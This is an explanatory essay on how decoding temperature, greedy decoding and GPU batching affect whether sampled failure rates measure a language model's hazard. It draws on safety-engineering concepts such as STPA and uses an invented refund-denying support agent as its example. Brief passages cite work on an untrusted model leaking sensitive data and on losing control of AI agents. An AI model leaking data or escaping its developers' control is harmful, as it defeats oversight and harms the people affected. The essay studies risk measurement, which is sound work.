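# Temperature-zero decoding and whether sampled failure rates measure a language model's hazard

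## How a language model's scores become text, and what safety engineers mean by hazard

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time. In ordinary use, the software running it picks each piece partly at random, so testers send the same request many times and report how often the model fails. If the randomness can be switched off, what does that failure rate measure?

"Random" can refer to several steps in the production of a text, and "hazard" has two precise technical meanings in safety engineering. Both words need defining before anyone can usefully argue the question.

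### Tokens, scores and the softmax formula

Before a language model processes text, a separate program splits it into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, usually tens or hundreds of thousands. Given the text so far (the context), it computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher score means the token is more likely to come next.

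The model calculates the scores from the context using its weights, the numbers set during training. This calculation involves no randomness, so the same context, weights and numerical conditions yield the same scores, as Hydari and Iqbal (2026) stress in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run. Some training techniques do add randomness, such as dropout, which sets some of the model's internal values to zero at random, but standard software turns dropout off after training.

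Scores are not yet probabilities. They can be negative, and they do not add up to anything in particular. A formula called the softmax converts them:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, a positive number that comes from the settings, not the weights. Exponentiating makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to one.

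The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is $e^{(z_i - z_j)/T}$, so it depends only on the gap between their scores and the temperature $T$. Lowering the temperature can turn a modest lead into a near-certainty, while raising it moves the tokens towards equal probabilities. The ranking stays the same. Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that temperature alone cannot rule out a token, because no token's probability reaches zero, however low its score.

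### Greedy decoding and sampling

Decoding is the procedure that then selects one token. Greedy decoding takes the top-scoring token every time, while sampling draws a token at random according to the softmax probabilities. Aboulalaâ compares the draw to throwing a dart that is equally likely to land anywhere on a line of length one. The line is divided into one piece per token, each as long as that token's probability, so a token with 45% of the line gets hit 45% of the time. Changing the temperature changes the lengths of the pieces.

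To sample a token, a computer uses a number between 0 and 1 from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random for practical purposes but follows entirely from a starting value, the seed. With the same seed, scores and settings, a sampled run repeats exactly. Hydari and Iqbal supply a script in which two separately loaded copies of GPT-2, a small early language model, should write the same sampled text token for token. Sampling is therefore also deterministic if the seed counts as an input.

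Software often removes the less probable tokens altogether before sampling, which temperature does not do. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps only as many of the most probable tokens as are needed for their probabilities to add up to at least p, commonly 0.9 or 0.95. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

### Four actions and three temperatures

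Hydari and Iqbal work through the example of a customer-support agent, meaning a language model that runs in a loop with tools it can call, such as an order database. The context is "refund order please". To keep the arithmetic small, the vocabulary has only four tokens, and each stands for a whole action: look up the order, escalate the case, ask a clarifying question, deny the request. (A real tokenizer would split each of these names into several tokens.)

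The scores come from multiplying two short lists of numbers. One list represents the context, here (1.0, 0.5), and each action has its own list, fixed in training. For `lookup_order`, with the list (2.0, 1.0), the score is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The other three actions come to 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The softmax then gives these probabilities:

| Action | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 | Greedy decoding |
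|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `lookup_order` | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% | always |
| `escalate_case` | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% | never |
| `ask_clarify` | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% | never |
| `deny_request` | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% | never |

Suppose the company owes the refund, so a denial counts as a failure. A tester who sent this request 1,000 times would expect about one denial at T = 0.5, 19 at T = 1 and 79 at T = 2. The tester would never see one under greedy decoding. Before rounding, the denial rate at T = 2 is about a hundred times the rate at T = 0.5. That difference comes entirely from the temperature, since the model's scores are the same in every column.

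Changing the temperature can change the result of a single draw, even with the same random number. If that number is 0.95 and the options are laid out in the order of the table, the draw selects `escalate_case` at T = 0.5, `ask_clarify` at T = 1 and `deny_request` at T = 2.

Trimming can matter just as much. Suppose the software applies top-p with p = 0.95 after the temperature, which is the usual order. At T = 1, the three leading actions have 98.1% of the probability, so the software deletes `deny_request` and the denial rate falls from 1.9% to exactly zero. At T = 2, they have only 92.1%, so it keeps `deny_request` and the rate stays at 7.9%.

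This doesn't make low temperatures safe. Greedy decoding never denies the refund here only because `deny_request` doesn't have the top score in this particular context. If it did, greedy decoding would deny the refund on every run, while sampling would sometimes produce a better action. The numbers are also invented for illustration, so they don't show how often any real model would deny a refund.

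### What "temperature zero" means

The softmax divides by the temperature T, so it is undefined at T = 0, and software that accepts a setting of 0 has to treat it as a special case. According to Hydari and Iqbal, implementations usually switch to greedy or near-greedy decoding. "Temperature zero" therefore normally refers to a different procedure rather than sampling at a very low temperature.

As the temperature T approaches zero, the softmax probability of the top-scoring token approaches 1, and greedy decoding picks that same token. The two methods differ only when tokens tie exactly for the top score, which is rare. In a tie, the limit of the softmax splits the probability evenly between the tied tokens, whereas greedy decoding always picks the same one, typically the one that comes first in the vocabulary.

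Greedy decoding can also be described without division. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), a paper on how readily models reproduce their training text, describes it as top-k sampling with k = 1. Only the highest-scoring token is kept, so the temperature makes no difference.

Aboulalaâ describes a way to draw a token without cutting up a line. The method divides each score by T, adds an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution to each result, and picks the token with the largest total. This gives each token exactly its softmax probability. Multiplying all the totals by T doesn't change which one is largest, so the method is equivalent to adding noise proportional to T to the original scores and picking the token with the highest result. At T = 0 there is no noise, so the method becomes greedy decoding.

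Aboulalaâ leans against the view that sampling only blurs what the model "really" computed. The basic training of a language model adjusts the weights so that the probabilities at T = 1 fit the training text, and untrimmed sampling at T = 1 is the only decoding rule that reproduces the fitted distribution exactly. If a continuation is right in 45% of similar contexts, writing it every time, rather than 45% of the time, over-represents it. The mathematics alone doesn't settle which setting shows the model as it is.

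Greedy decoding can produce different text from the same prompt on a commercial service, because small numerical differences in the serving system can shift the scores and change which of two nearly tied tokens scores highest.

### One token after another

Once the decoder has picked a token, the software appends it to the context and the model computes new scores for the longer text. A different choice at one position therefore changes the scores at every later position. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a data agent that writes a database query. One run filters for records with the status "active", and another also includes "pending". The two queries are nearly identical as text, but they can return different records, and the agent's next step depends on the records it gets.

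The small chance of picking an implausible token at each step accumulates over a long answer. If implausible tokens hold 3% of the probability at each step, as Aboulalaâ supposes, a 500-token answer sampled without trimming has about a one in four million chance of containing none. A single implausible token can throw off the rest of the answer, since every later score depends on it.

Greedy decoding also produces text that is rather atypical of what the model can write. If the most probable token has a probability of 45% at each of ten steps, sampling at T = 1 will reproduce the greedy text about once in 2,900 runs. The greedy text may not even be the most probable one. If the first token is A with probability 60% or B with probability 40%, and the most probable continuation has a probability of 50% after A but 90% after B, greedy decoding chooses A and produces a text with probability 30%.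 The most probable text that begins with B has probability 36%.

The chance of a bad outcome is the sum of the probabilities of all possible bad texts. Nobody can list every possible text to compute this sum, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 texts of just twenty tokens. Repeated sampling estimates the sum without the list. Bounds computed by other means also depend on the decoding settings. For example, *BEAVER* (2025) presents a deterministic verifier for language models whose probability bounds apply to the distribution those settings define.

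### Hazard as a state

In everyday English, the wrongful denial in the support example might be "a 1.9% hazard", and no one would object. Many safety engineers would.

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, define a hazard as a state of a system, or a set of conditions, that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. A loss is anything that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, from deaths to leaked data to unhappy customers. (STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, is a method for working out how a system could get into such states. It rests on Leveson's theory that accidents come from inadequate control of a system, and so can happen when no part has broken.)

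In their example of a nuclear power plant, the hazard is the release of radioactive material. Whether anyone dies also depends on the wind and on how close the nearest town is, but engineers can control the release and not the wind. The definition doesn't include probability, so a release is a hazard whether engineers expect one every ten years or one every million.

For the support agent, the hazard would be something like "the system denies refunds that the company owes", linked to a loss of customer satisfaction. It should not mention tokens or temperature, because Leveson and Thomas want hazards to describe the whole system rather than one component's behaviour. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to an AI company that uses an untrusted model for its own research. One hazard on his list, "LLM agent transmits sensitive data to external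 entities", likewise describes a condition to prevent and includes no number.

Other safety engineers use the word differently. Mylius contrasts the STPA definition with the traditional one, in which a hazard is a potential source of harm, typically arising from the failure of a component. A glossary of system safety, *Definitions and Terminology*, defines a hazard as a phenomenon that substantially raises risk, where risk means the expected value of harm. The glossary also contains the objection that worst-case definitions, read naively, would count every routine flight as a hazard, because an airliner can fly into a storm. Leveson and Thomas deal with this by requiring that a hazard be a state worth preventing, which flight is not. That seems good enough for practical work, though it leaves a good deal to the analyst's judgement. The glossary's own definition has a different drawback, which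 is that it implicitly depends on probability, since expected harm depends on how likely the harm is.

### Hazard as a rate, and the probability of failure

Reliability theory uses the same word for a number. The hazard rate is the rate at which items fail at a given age, among those that have lasted that long. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, lists "hazard rate" as another name for the instantaneous failure rate (and, more colourfully, "force of mortality"). IEEE's *Hazard Function* gives the formula:

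$$h(t) = \frac{f(t)}{1 - F(t)}$$

Here $F(t)$ is the probability that the item has failed by time $t$, and $f(t)$ is the corresponding density, roughly the share of all items that fail per unit of time around $t$. If the hazard rate is a constant $\lambda$, the chance of lasting until time $t$ is $e^{-\lambda t}$.

Leveson and Thomas give a real estimate of this kind. The manufacturer of an aircraft's lithium-ion batteries calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, or $10^{-7}$ times per flight hour if the rate is constant. In 2013, two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. Such estimates assume that failures behave like random events. Leveson and Thomas argue that software does not meet this assumption, a claim that other engineers have disputed for decades.

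Repeated sampling of a language model estimates a failure probability, which is the chance that one request ends in a specified bad outcome under stated conditions of use. This probability is per request, not per hour. The stated conditions must include the decoding settings and the request profile, which is how often each kind of request comes in. The 1.9% in the support example is a failure probability for a single context, at T = 1, without trimming.

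A small chance of failure per request adds up quickly over many requests. If 100 such requests each carried the 1.9% chance independently, the chance of at least one wrongful denial would be about 86%. At T = 0.5 it would be about 8%. Under greedy decoding with steady scores, any one fixed request either always fails or never fails, so a failure rate between zero and one can only come from combining results across different requests.

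A numeric risk tolerance is the highest such figure that someone has decided to accept, for example one wrongful denial in 100 requests. It must use the same units as the quantity it limits. *Definitions and Terminology* puts the chance of dying on German roads at roughly 1 in 15,000 per year and the chance of dying on a commercial flight, from an old study of certain airlines, at about 1 in 4.5 million per flight. Comparing the two requires knowing how many flights a person takes in a year. Similarly, a per-request limit could permit one failure a month or one a minute, depending on traffic. With a limit of 1 in 100, the support agent passes at T = 0.5 and fails at T = 1, even though its weights are the same.

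The phrase "underlying hazard" is therefore ambiguous. Someone who complains that sampled failure rates miss a model's underlying hazard may mean a dangerous state that the system can get into, such as denying refunds that the company owes. No temperature setting makes that state less dangerous, though greedy decoding or trimming may keep the system from reaching it in a particular context. Or they may mean a true frequency of failure that belongs to the model and that sampling only approximates. In the four-action example, there is no such frequency until someone specifies the decoding settings. An argument that switches from the first meaning to the second can look valid when it isn't.

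## The argument from temperature zero, premise by premise

The case against sampled failure rates starts from a fact about software and ends with a claim about risk. It has five premises:

1. With the weights, the context and the arithmetic fixed, the model computes the same scores every time.
2. The only random step is the decoder's draw.
3. Anyone who runs the model can change the draw, or remove it by setting the temperature to zero, without touching the weights.
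4. Whatever changes while the weights stay the same is not a property of the model.
5. A risk figure should describe the model's underlying hazard.

Therefore, sampled failure rates do not supply the risk figure.

Nobody appears to have published the whole argument. The version above combines premises that different people hold, mostly for other purposes, and some of those people would reject the conclusion.

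The refund example shows why the argument is tempting. The support agent's rate of wrongful denials changes with the temperature, even though its weights stay the same. The rate seems an odd measure of how dangerous the model is if an administrator can change it on a settings page.

### Who holds which premise

Hydari and Iqbal accept the first three premises, with some qualifications. Randomness inside the model itself would make premise 2 false, but they argue that two features of recent models don't introduce it. "Reasoning" models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, and the steps can differ from run to run. The decoder samples these steps token by token, so the variation can still come from the draw. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their specialised sub-networks, but that choice depends on the data and need not involve chance.

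Still, premise 2 holds only for a single call to the model under controlled conditions. An agent also depends on live databases, time limits and users' replies, which can vary even when the seed is fixed. Premise 1 also holds only if the arithmetic is fixed. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) describes a common belief that temperature zero makes ChatGPT deterministic, because the scores depend only on the input and the weights. The study's tests contradicted this belief, but they don't refute premise 1, since a commercial service may not keep the arithmetic fixed.

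Hydari and Iqbal come close to premise 4 when they call it imprecise to describe a model as inherently stochastic, because the same model can often run with or without sampling. But their point is about where randomness comes from, while premise 4 is a general rule about what counts as a property of a model. They also don't draw the argument's conclusion. For deployed agents whose behaviour varies, they recommend measuring success rates, failure modes and variance across runs. They recommend greedy or seeded runs for diagnosis, such as checking whether a new prompt caused a change in behaviour.

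*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) disagrees with premise 4, at least about risk. It defines risk for a model together with a decoding policy, so changing the policy can change the risk. Under greedy decoding, the measured risk of a prompt depends only on whether one text is harmful. The paper argues that this creates an illusion of robustness, because the greedy text can be harmless while harmful texts have substantial probability. This is a good objection to treating the greedy result as the model's true risk, but a defender of the argument can accept it and say that neither the greedy nor the sampled figure is the true one. Whether premise 4 is correct depends on whether "the model" means the weights alone or the configured system (the weights plus the settings, software, prompts and tools they run with).

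Premise 5 resembles an idea from quantitative risk assessment, the practice of putting numbers on risk. Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014), in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, describe two standards that other researchers have proposed for judging such numbers. A number is valid under the first if it is close to the "underlying true risk", and under the second if it adequately describes the assessor's uncertainty about something unknown.

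The second standard does not support premise 5. Suppose an assessor knows the support agent's scores but not its temperature, and considers T = 0.5, T = 1 and T = 2 equally likely. The assessor's probability that this request ends in a wrongful denial is then the average of the three rates, about 3.3%. If the assessor learns that the company uses T = 1, that probability should change to 1.9%. Each figure correctly describes what the assessor knew at the time, and neither is meant to describe the weights alone.

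### Gaps between the premises and the conclusion

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. A measurement that depends on a setting can still reveal something that doesn't. If $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the probabilities of two tokens under untrimmed sampling, the softmax formula gives:

$$z_i - z_j = T \ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}$$

In the refund example, a denial is 0.030 times as likely as an order lookup at T = 1, and the natural logarithm of 0.030 is about −3.5. At T = 2, a denial is 0.174 times as likely, and the logarithm is about −1.75. Multiplying that by the temperature, 2, gives −3.5 again, so both sampled rates give the same gap between the scores. The weights and the context fix that gap (premise 1), so a tester who knows the temperature can learn about the model from sampled rates.

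The conversion isn't this simple for long answers, because each token changes the later scores and many different texts can count as the same failure. But the argument still has a gap. To close it, a defender would have to add the premise that a rate which isn't a property of the model can't be evidence about a property of the model, and the refund example is a counterexample to that premise.

Premise 5 has a separate problem because "underlying hazard" is ambiguous. If the phrase means a dangerous state, no failure rate describes it at any temperature. If it means a true frequency of failure that belongs to the weights, premises 3 and 4 imply that no such frequency exists. In that case, no method could supply the figure that premise 5 requires, which is a problem with the premise rather than with sampling in particular.

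### Three conclusions of different strength

Someone who finds the argument persuasive might take away any of three conclusions, which need different premises.

| Conclusion | Numbered premises needed | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The rate holds only for a stated setting | 3 | Changing the draw changes the rate |
| The rate is not a property of the weights | 3 and 4 | Changing the draw changes the rate |
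| No meaningful failure probability exists | 1, 2 and 3 | A deterministic process has no failure probability, and a probability that someone could remove is meaningless |

It is hard to dispute that a rate holds only for a stated setting, and this already matters for numeric tolerances. Rae and colleagues point out that an assessor comparing an estimate with a limit needs the error to be smaller than the margin between them. If the limit is one wrongful denial in 100 requests, the support agent is 0.92 percentage points below it at T = 0.5, but moving to T = 1 adds 1.84 points to the agent's rate and puts it over the limit. An assessor who doesn't know the temperature can't tell whether the agent meets the limit, however many times the tester repeated the request.

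The conclusion that the rate is not a property of the weights also requires premise 4, but not premises 1 and 2. Even if a model had random noise inside it, its failure rate could change with the temperature, and premise 4 would still rule the rate out as a property of the weights. In practice, this means only that two companies using the same weights can't exchange failure rates unless they also exchange their settings.

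The claim that no meaningful failure probability exists would make numeric tolerances pointless, but it is by far the hardest to support. It needs two assumptions that aren't among the five premises. The first is that deterministic processes have no failure probabilities, which engineers dispute. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), for example, gives a deterministic image-recognition component a failure probability by treating its input images as random. The second is that a probability is meaningless if someone could remove the random step. But the odds in roulette are meaningful while the casino spins the wheel, even though it could stop spinning it.

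### Why the argument appeals to critics of numeric tolerances

Some assessors want AI developers to state numeric tolerances. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives developers credit for expressing the risk they will accept as severity multiplied by probability, both as numbers. One developer scored 0% on that criterion and 10% on a less demanding one, which combines described scenarios with numeric probabilities. It received the 10% for mentioning an intention to quantify risks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts qualitative and semi-quantitative estimates as well as quantitative ones, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

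Nancy Leveson, the MIT safety engineer who co-wrote the STPA handbook, is the best-known systems-theoretic critic of such numbers. She mainly criticizes probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates risk by assigning probabilities to failures and combining them.

Leveson (2011) argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that reliability and safety are different properties. A reliable component does what its specification requires, and a safe system avoids unacceptable losses. Her example is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Its landing legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent, as expected. The software treated the signals as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines. The spacecraft crashed even though the legs and the software both met their requirements. A calculation based on the parts' failure probabilities would have missed this accident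 because no part failed.

Her account of software leads to the same conclusion. Leveson describes a program as the design of a machine separated from its physical form, and Leveson (2019) calls software "pure design" in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*. Software doesn't wear out, so a second copy gives no protection against a mistake that both copies contain. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), she writes that software doesn't "fail" unless the hardware under it fails. It causes losses by doing what its developers intended in a system where that behaviour is unsafe.

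On this view, accidents come largely from interactions, and Leveson thinks that multiplying probabilities hides those interactions. At the Bhopal chemical plant in India, the vent scrubber, flare tower, refrigeration unit and several other protections were all out of operation when toxic gas escaped. An analyst who treated these failures as independent would have found the combination too unlikely to consider, but they had common causes in engineering and management decisions.

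Her most telling example is an Air Force system with two relief valves, a main one and a backup. An operator commanded the main valve to open, and its indicator light came on even though the valve had stayed shut, because the circuit detected only whether power had reached the valve. The operator therefore left the backup closed, and the system exploded. A detailed probabilistic assessment had correctly put a low probability on both valves failing together, but it had left out the wiring error. Leveson says that nobody could have quantified the probability of that error, and that anyone who had found it should have fixed it rather than tried to quantify it.

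The temperature-zero argument could appeal to someone who accepts all this. A language model that samples looks like a poor fit for Leveson's account of software, because one of its steps does behave like chance. Without that step, the model looks like the software she describes. It repeats the same bad output whenever the exact conditions recur, and the cause lies in its design.

But her case doesn't depend on the argument, and the argument shouldn't be attributed to her. Her book and her 2019 paper deal with aircraft, spacecraft and industrial plants, and the 2026 paper mentions AI only in passing. Her objections would apply to a component failure rate measured at any temperature, including zero. She also doesn't want to replace the sampled frequency with the truer one that premise 5 seems to offer. In the 2011 book, she proposes that people may understand risk best through something other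 than probabilities.

Critics who write about frontier AI (the most capable current models) have other reasons too. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, study the danger that a developer loses control of AI agents working on its own code and infrastructure. They say quantitative modelling fails here because there is no accepted way to divide the danger into steps, no past catastrophe from which to estimate a rate, and no mature test of whether a model tends to behave dangerously. *Dark Speculation* (2025) goes further and argues that people can't yet conceive of all the relevant harms, let alone assign them probabilities. These objections would still apply if every model used greedy decoding.

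### STAMP and STPA

Leveson's alternative is STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), the theory of accidents that STPA is based on. In STAMP, a controller, which may be a person, a program or a management team, acts on a process, receives feedback and keeps an internal picture of the process's state. Losses happen when the controls don't keep the system within its safety constraints. Leveson therefore defines risk by how well the controls can enforce those constraints, rather than by the probability and severity of failures.

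STPA has four steps. Analysts identify the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, list the control actions that could lead to a hazard, and then work out how each of those actions could come about.

For the support agent, the hazard is that the system denies refunds the company owes, and one unsafe control action is sending a denial when a refund is owed. This could happen because the agent never looked up the order, the database returned an out-of-date record, or the decoder drew a low-scoring token. A suitable constraint might be that the refund system never carries out a denial until a separate check has confirmed it. Temperature is one cause among several, and setting it to zero would not correct the out-of-date record.

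The evidence that STPA works better than older methods is encouraging but thin. Leveson describes a fertiliser plant where STPA was compared with HAZOP, an established method that looks for deviations from intended operation. The HAZOP team produced 436 recommended actions but missed a requirement for a gas supply valve that contributed to a later hydrogen fire. An STPA team that hadn't heard of the fire anticipated its causes with less than half the people and time. That is one plant, and Leveson says scientific comparisons in the process industry are only beginning. The study also compared two ways of finding hazards, so it can't show whether putting a number on them is useful.

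STPA also depends on judgement. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts working from the same material would probably draw different control structures and list different hazards. They present their methods as a complement to tests of the model.

### The defence of quantification

Rae and colleagues defend quantification, but they concede that the usual claim that its estimates are accurate enough in the real world to compare with a target is false. They also explain why experience rarely corrects a bad estimate. If an assessment predicts one accident in a million years, forty years without an accident is almost no evidence that it was right.

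Rae and colleagues still decline to tell engineers to stop using quantitative risk assessment. Any well-regulated safety process has to judge how large a risk is, and they count that judgement as quantitative risk assessment by definition. They believe that the practice, done well, probably helps people design safer systems, though they admit they can't show it. They add that many of its flaws are equally present in assessments that use words. They also consider it a "black art" in itself to separate good assessments from bad ones, as other defenders try to do.

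Some of Leveson's objections also don't apply to sampled failure rates. The assessments she criticises multiply estimates for separate parts, which falsely assumes that the parts fail independently. A tester who runs the whole support agent 1,000 times and counts the denials doesn't need that assumption. If two weaknesses tend to occur together, the count includes their joint effect, at least for the conditions in the test. The tester can also count a denial without knowing which flaw caused it. Leveson's advice to fix a design error instead of measuring it makes sense for a badly wired indicator, but it is harder to follow when the error is spread across a language model's weights and nobody knows which ones to change.

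Her distinction between reliability and safety still holds. Suppose the company's refund policy contains a mistake, and the agent follows the policy perfectly. If the tester counts only departures from the policy, the failure rate is zero at every temperature, even though customers keep losing money the company owes them. An analyst using STPA could find that problem, but a tester checking outputs against the same policy would not, however many they sampled.

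However, the company can't use STPA alone to determine when its controls are good enough. Suppose the separate check on denials catches nine in ten wrongful ones, whatever their cause. For the example request at T = 1, the rate of wrongful denials would fall from 1.9% to about 0.19%. That would meet a limit of one in 100 but not one in 1,000, and the company can't know this without estimating the rate.

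## Why temperature zero is not fully deterministic in practice

Premises 1 and 2 of the argument (fixed conditions give fixed scores, and only the decoder's draw is random) describe how software behaves, so they can be tested. Answers at temperature zero vary in ChatGPT, and also in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for running language models, when they run in their ordinary modes.

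Much of the later work builds on Horace He's explanation in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post on the blog of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. He traced the variation to rounding errors that depend on how busy the server is.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually store fractions and very large numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets the scale. Because they keep only so many digits, they have to round the result of most additions, and the rounding depends on which numbers they add first. Most programming languages will reproduce this example, in which `1e20` is a 1 followed by twenty zeros:

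- `(0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20` gives 0
- `0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20)` gives 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is far too small to change any digit that the computer keeps for `1e20`, so the subtraction gives 0. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel first, so the result is 0.1. In ordinary algebra the two expressions are equal.

Thinking Machines Lab illustrates rounding errors with a format that keeps only three significant digits, in which 1230 + 23.4 comes to 1250 instead of 1253.4. The errors are normally much smaller than that. Suppose a computer adds 1000, 4, 4 and 4 in this format. Working from left to right, it rounds 1004 down to 1000 three times and ends with 1000. Working in pairs, it gets 1000 from the first pair and 8 from the second, then rounds their sum, 1008, to 1010. The exact answer is 1012. The computer is working correctly in both cases, and each order gives the same total every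 time.

A language model computes its scores through a huge number of such additions. In the refund example, the score for looking up the order was the sum of two products, but a real model adds up thousands of products for each score, after many layers of similar sums.

### Why racing threads are mostly not to blame

Language models usually run on GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel on separate cores. According to a common explanation, the cores finish in an unpredictable order, and each adds its result to a shared total as soon as it is done. The order of addition and the resulting rounding would then differ from run to run.

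Some GPU programs do work this way, through an operation called an atomic add. But Thinking Machines Lab points out that the forward pass, the calculation that turns a context into scores, typically contains no atomic adds. If there are many sums, the software can give each core whole sums, so no two cores add to the same total. If there are few, it can split each sum into pieces and combine them in a fixed order. In a simple test, multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave the same result every time, down to the last bit.

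In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) still give the older explanation, attributing the changing order of operations partly to how a GPU schedules its threads. But their experiment can't separate the two explanations, because they ran each test prompt alongside randomly chosen other prompts, which can change the arithmetic without any race between threads.

### How other people's requests change the arithmetic

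Processing one request at a time would leave most of a GPU idle, so serving software batches many requests together. New requests join the batch and finished ones leave between tokens, so the batch size changes with traffic.

A kernel is a program that carries out one operation on a GPU. For speed, kernel libraries divide up the work differently depending on the size of the input. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a GPU with two cores running a kernel that adds four numbers, a, b, c and d, for each request. If there is only one request, splitting its sum keeps both cores busy, and the result is (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four requests, each core can take whole requests and add their numbers from left to right, which gives ((a + b) + c) + d. If a request's numbers are 1000, 4, 4 and 4 in the three-digit format, their sum is 1010 when the request is processed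 alone but 1000 when it is processed with three others.

No information passes between the requests. The other requests only change the order in which the GPU adds this request's numbers.

A kernel is batch-invariant if a request's result does not depend on how many other requests the kernel processes at the same time. Most standard kernels are not batch-invariant. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as the first of 2,048 rows, and the two results differed by up to 1,669. The gap is so large because the example adds products as large as a million that nearly cancel. Each version gave the same result every time it was run on the same hardware and software.

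### Three operations and how to fix them

Only operations that add up many numbers can cause this problem. In a standard language model running on a single GPU, these are normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. Engineers can make each of them batch-invariant by keeping the order of addition the same for every batch size, but this usually makes them somewhat slower.

Normalisation rescales the list of numbers that represents a token so that they don't become too large or too small. The common version, RMSNorm, uses the average of their squares, which requires a sum. A kernel normally gives each list to one core, so a bigger batch gives each core more lists but doesn't change the order of addition within each list. When a batch is so small that there are more cores than lists, a fast kernel splits each sum between several cores, which does change the order. Thinking Machines Lab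 suggests never splitting, because a small batch finishes quickly even if some cores are idle. Another solution is to split the sums the same way for every batch size, but this creates unnecessary work for large batches.

In matrix multiplication, every number in the result is a sum of products. A kernel cuts the result into tiles and gives each tile to a core. A 1,024 by 1,024 result has only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, which would leave 50 cores idle on the 114-core GPUs that Gond, Kamath and colleagues used in *LLM-42* (2026). A kernel can avoid this with a technique called split-K, which divides each sum of K products among several cores and combines their partial totals. Whether a kernel uses split-K depends on the size of the input, and therefore on the batch. Small batches may also use different hardware instructions that add in a different order.

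The fix is to choose one configuration and use it for every size. This made Thinking Machines Lab's kernel about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library. Gond and colleagues found it was 63% slower on a matrix size taken from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The kernel reached 194 trillion operations per second, against 527 trillion for the standard library. The slowdown evidently varies a lot with the hardware and the matrices.

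Attention is the step in which the model draws on earlier tokens. The server stores intermediate results for those tokens, called keys and values, in the KV cache. Each new token requires sums over the whole cache, which can be very long, while each request contributes only one new token at a time. Split-KV therefore divides the cache into pieces for different cores. A typical kernel chooses the number of pieces based on how many cores it needs to keep busy, so it might split a cache of 1,000 entries into four pieces of 250 in one batch and two pieces of 500 in another. Keeping the piece size constant prevents this variation. With a size of 256, the same cache always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

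The order of addition can also change in attention, because some kernels process cached and new entries separately. If a kernel works in blocks of 32, then 80 cached entries and 48 new ones take up five blocks when processed separately (three and two) but only four when processed together, so the numbers are added in a different order. Thinking Machines Lab solves this by writing the new entries into the cache before the attention kernel starts.

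### Three senses of "deterministic"

These details explain why engineers can call a server deterministic while its users get different answers to the same prompt. "Deterministic" can mean that repeating the whole run gives the same outputs, that a request gives the same output whichever batch it lands in, or that a user gets the same answer over time.

| What someone repeats | Ordinary greedy decoding | Greedy decoding with batch-invariant kernels |
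|---|---|---|
| The same request in the same batch | Same scores | Same scores |
| The same request in any batch | Scores can differ | Same scores |
| The same request to the same service, days apart | Answer can differ | Same answer if the provider has changed nothing else |

The last row depends on more than the batch. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee for their own system, for example, doesn't cover changes to the hardware, kernel version, number format or number of GPUs sharing the model's calculations. A provider could change any of these without changing the weights.

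Premise 1 still holds, but its requirement of fixed arithmetic is much stricter than it sounds. On a shared server, the batch size must also stay fixed, and the user can neither see nor control it.

Premise 2 needs a correction. Server traffic varies in ways that a user can't predict, and its effect looks like chance to the user, even though the server draws no random number when traffic picks up. Setting the temperature to zero removes the decoder's random draw but not this variation. A defender of the argument can repair the premise by requiring the server to use batch-invariant kernels or an equivalent. Engineers can build such a system, but it isn't what most people have in mind when they set the temperature to zero.

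### One thousand greedy completions

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, at temperature zero, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the physicist's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", both of which are correct. The 992 must have diverged from one another later, since no text appeared more than 78 times.

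When the lab repeated the experiment with batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical. This is strong evidence for the lab's explanation, because only the kernels had changed. But the experiment used one prompt and one model, so the figure of 80 texts is weak evidence of how much other answers would vary.

### Near ties and token flips

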